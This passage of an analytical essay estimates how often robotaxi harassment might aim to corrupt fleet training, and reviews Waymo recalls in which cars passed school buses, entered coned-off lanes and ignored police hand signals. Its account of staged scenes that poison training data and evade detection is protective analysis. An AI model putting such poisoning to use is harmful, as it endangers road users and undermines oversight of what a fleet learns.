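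A surgeon would notice a death. Someone who investigates a blocked robotaxi could easily fail to notice that the person was aiming at its training, so the rule needs an adjustment. Let *p* be the share of episodes in which someone had that aim, and let *d* be the chance of recognising such an episode. Each episode then has a chance of *p* × *d* of becoming a known case. If there are *N* independent episodes, the chance that none of them becomes a known case is

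(1 − *p* × *d*)^*N*

The upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. When *p* × *d* is small, that gives

*p* ≈ 3 / (*N* × *d*)

With 100 episodes and a 5% chance of recognising each attempt, the limit is 3/(100 × 0.05), or 60%. Even if more than half of the people in those episodes had been trying to corrupt training, recognising none of them would not be very surprising.

| Independent episodes | Chance of recognising a case | Upper limit on the share |
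|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 3% |
| 100 | 50% | 6% |
| 100 | 5% | 60% |
| 100 | 1% | No limit, since the formula gives 300% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 6% |
| 6,000 | 5% | 1% |

The 5% chance of recognition is a guess. It is low because a cone looks the same whatever the motive of the person who placed it, so recognition would usually take a confession, a private message or a strange pattern across many recordings. Better investigation could raise that chance, and raising it to 50% would lower the limit as much as collecting ten times as many episodes.

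The episodes must also be independent, so the man in Denver counts once, not 30 times. With only 30 independent people or groups and a 5% chance of recognition, the formula gives 200%, so the lack of known cases would not rule anything out.

A more serious problem is that the sample may not include secret manipulation. The known episodes became public because someone broke a window, frightened a passenger, went to court or posted a video. A person who quietly put a few cones in an empty lane may have done none of these things. The limit therefore applies only to episodes that attract public attention. Studying more of them would make the limit more precise but would not show how people who manipulate the cars secretly behave.

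This doesn't make 60% a sensible estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, an article on estimating the risk of events that have not yet happened, warns that using such upper limits out of caution may backfire in later calculations. It recommends including whatever else is known in a prior, a description of what someone believes before seeing the data.

Starting with no opinion doesn't solve the problem, because more than one prior is meant to express that. If 100 episodes included no manipulation, and any manipulation would certainly have been recognised, a prior that treats every share from 0 to 100% as equally likely gives an average estimate of about 1%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives about 0.5%. The choice matters even more when recognition is poor, because the data have less influence on the estimate.

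There is considerable evidence about robotaxis beyond the absence of cases. Many participants have given other motives that fit what they did, and staging scenes to corrupt what the cars learn offers them no quick reward. The share of known episodes aimed at training is therefore probably far below 60%. This evidence is of little use for estimating what rivals or states do in secret.

### Teaching the fleet badly by accident

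Interference could also distort what a fleet learns even if no one intends it to. A company whose cars keep losing time to people with cones has a reason to train the cars to get past them. If that training doesn't clearly distinguish a cone on the hood from a cone that closes a lane, or a man blocking the car out of spite from a road worker, the cars might learn to discount cones and people they should stop for.

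A manipulator would have to get past the company's decision about what the software should learn, but here that decision would itself be the mistake. If engineers rewarded the cars too much for getting moving again, they could teach the wrong lesson even after removing every staged scene from the training data.

Even fairly accurate software could make this mistake often, because real cones are much more common than pranks. Suppose a fleet meets 10,000 sets of cones, of which 100 are pranks, and its software identifies each kind correctly 95% of the time. It would ignore 95 of the pranks, but also 495 of the 9,900 real closures. About five of every six sets it ignored would be real.

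There is no public evidence that an operator has adapted its cars to push past harassers, and some evidence against it. In January 2026, Waymo still refused to direct Fulop's car away while someone stood nearby. Waymo has a commercial reason to reconsider, since Fulop told The New York Times (reprinted in The Star) that he would avoid the service at night unless that policy changed. SFist (2026) asked whether the car should have tried to get away from the attacker even at the risk of hitting him or a pedestrian, and noted that Waymos had become more aggressive but remained very cautious near crosswalks with people around.

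Waymo deliberately made its cars more assertive. Its product director, Chris Ludwick, said this was necessary to expand in San Francisco because the city gets so busy (Bindley, 2025, *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*). For example, the cars now cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck. Ludwick did not mention people who block the cars deliberately. They may have added to the delays that Waymo wanted to reduce, but nobody has shown that they affected the decision.

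Pedestrians have noticed assertive driving too. One man told Bindley that a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had passed in front of it. A year earlier, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler had recorded more than a dozen Waymos driving past as he tried to use a crosswalk (Ionescu, 2024, *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*). The cars may have misjudged whether he was about to cross. Neither account connects the driving to harassment.

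Waymo's recalls show how trying to keep cars out of the way can go wrong. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo had designed its software to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. An August 2025 update changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that, the software treated some Waymos that had stopped for a school bus with flashing lights as blocking the bus, and they drove on while its stop sign was still out.

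Nobody was hurt, but police issued 12 citations. The update had reached most of the fleet by mid-September, and the first known failure happened on 22 September. The company's engineers worked out the cause in October, after noticing that the cars were passing school buses more often. The correction reached all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November, so the unwanted change lasted about two months across the fleet. A false lesson taught deliberately might not last long if it made the cars break an obvious rule, but one that affected a rarer situation could take longer to find.

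NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes how seven Waymos drove between the cones of a closed freeway lane near San Francisco on 18 May 2026 and into active construction. Waymo said the software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The report doesn't mention harassment, but it also doesn't explain where the wrong priorities came from. It therefore can't completely rule out that three years of coning pranks may have influenced the software's training and made the cars more likely to ignore cones.

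Waymo changed the software in June and resumed freeway trips, but the problem returned. Cars entered closed lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo released another update on 6 November meant to keep them out, but three days later three more drove into lanes closed off with cones (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). California then banned Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway trips nationwide. These months of trouble suggest that the software struggles with real cones even without pranks. An outsider who saw a Waymo ignore a cone would therefore have no good reason to blame a manipulator.

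Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, describes a second recall, filed on the same day in November 2026, because Waymos had failed to stay stopped for police officers' hand signals. The company was still working on a fix. Both recalls appear to cover all 4,488 cars in the fleet. An officer directing traffic and a protester blocking a car can stand in the same place and make the same hand signal. If Waymo trained its cars to be less patient with protesters, it would have to make sure that they still waited for officers, which they already sometimes fail to do.
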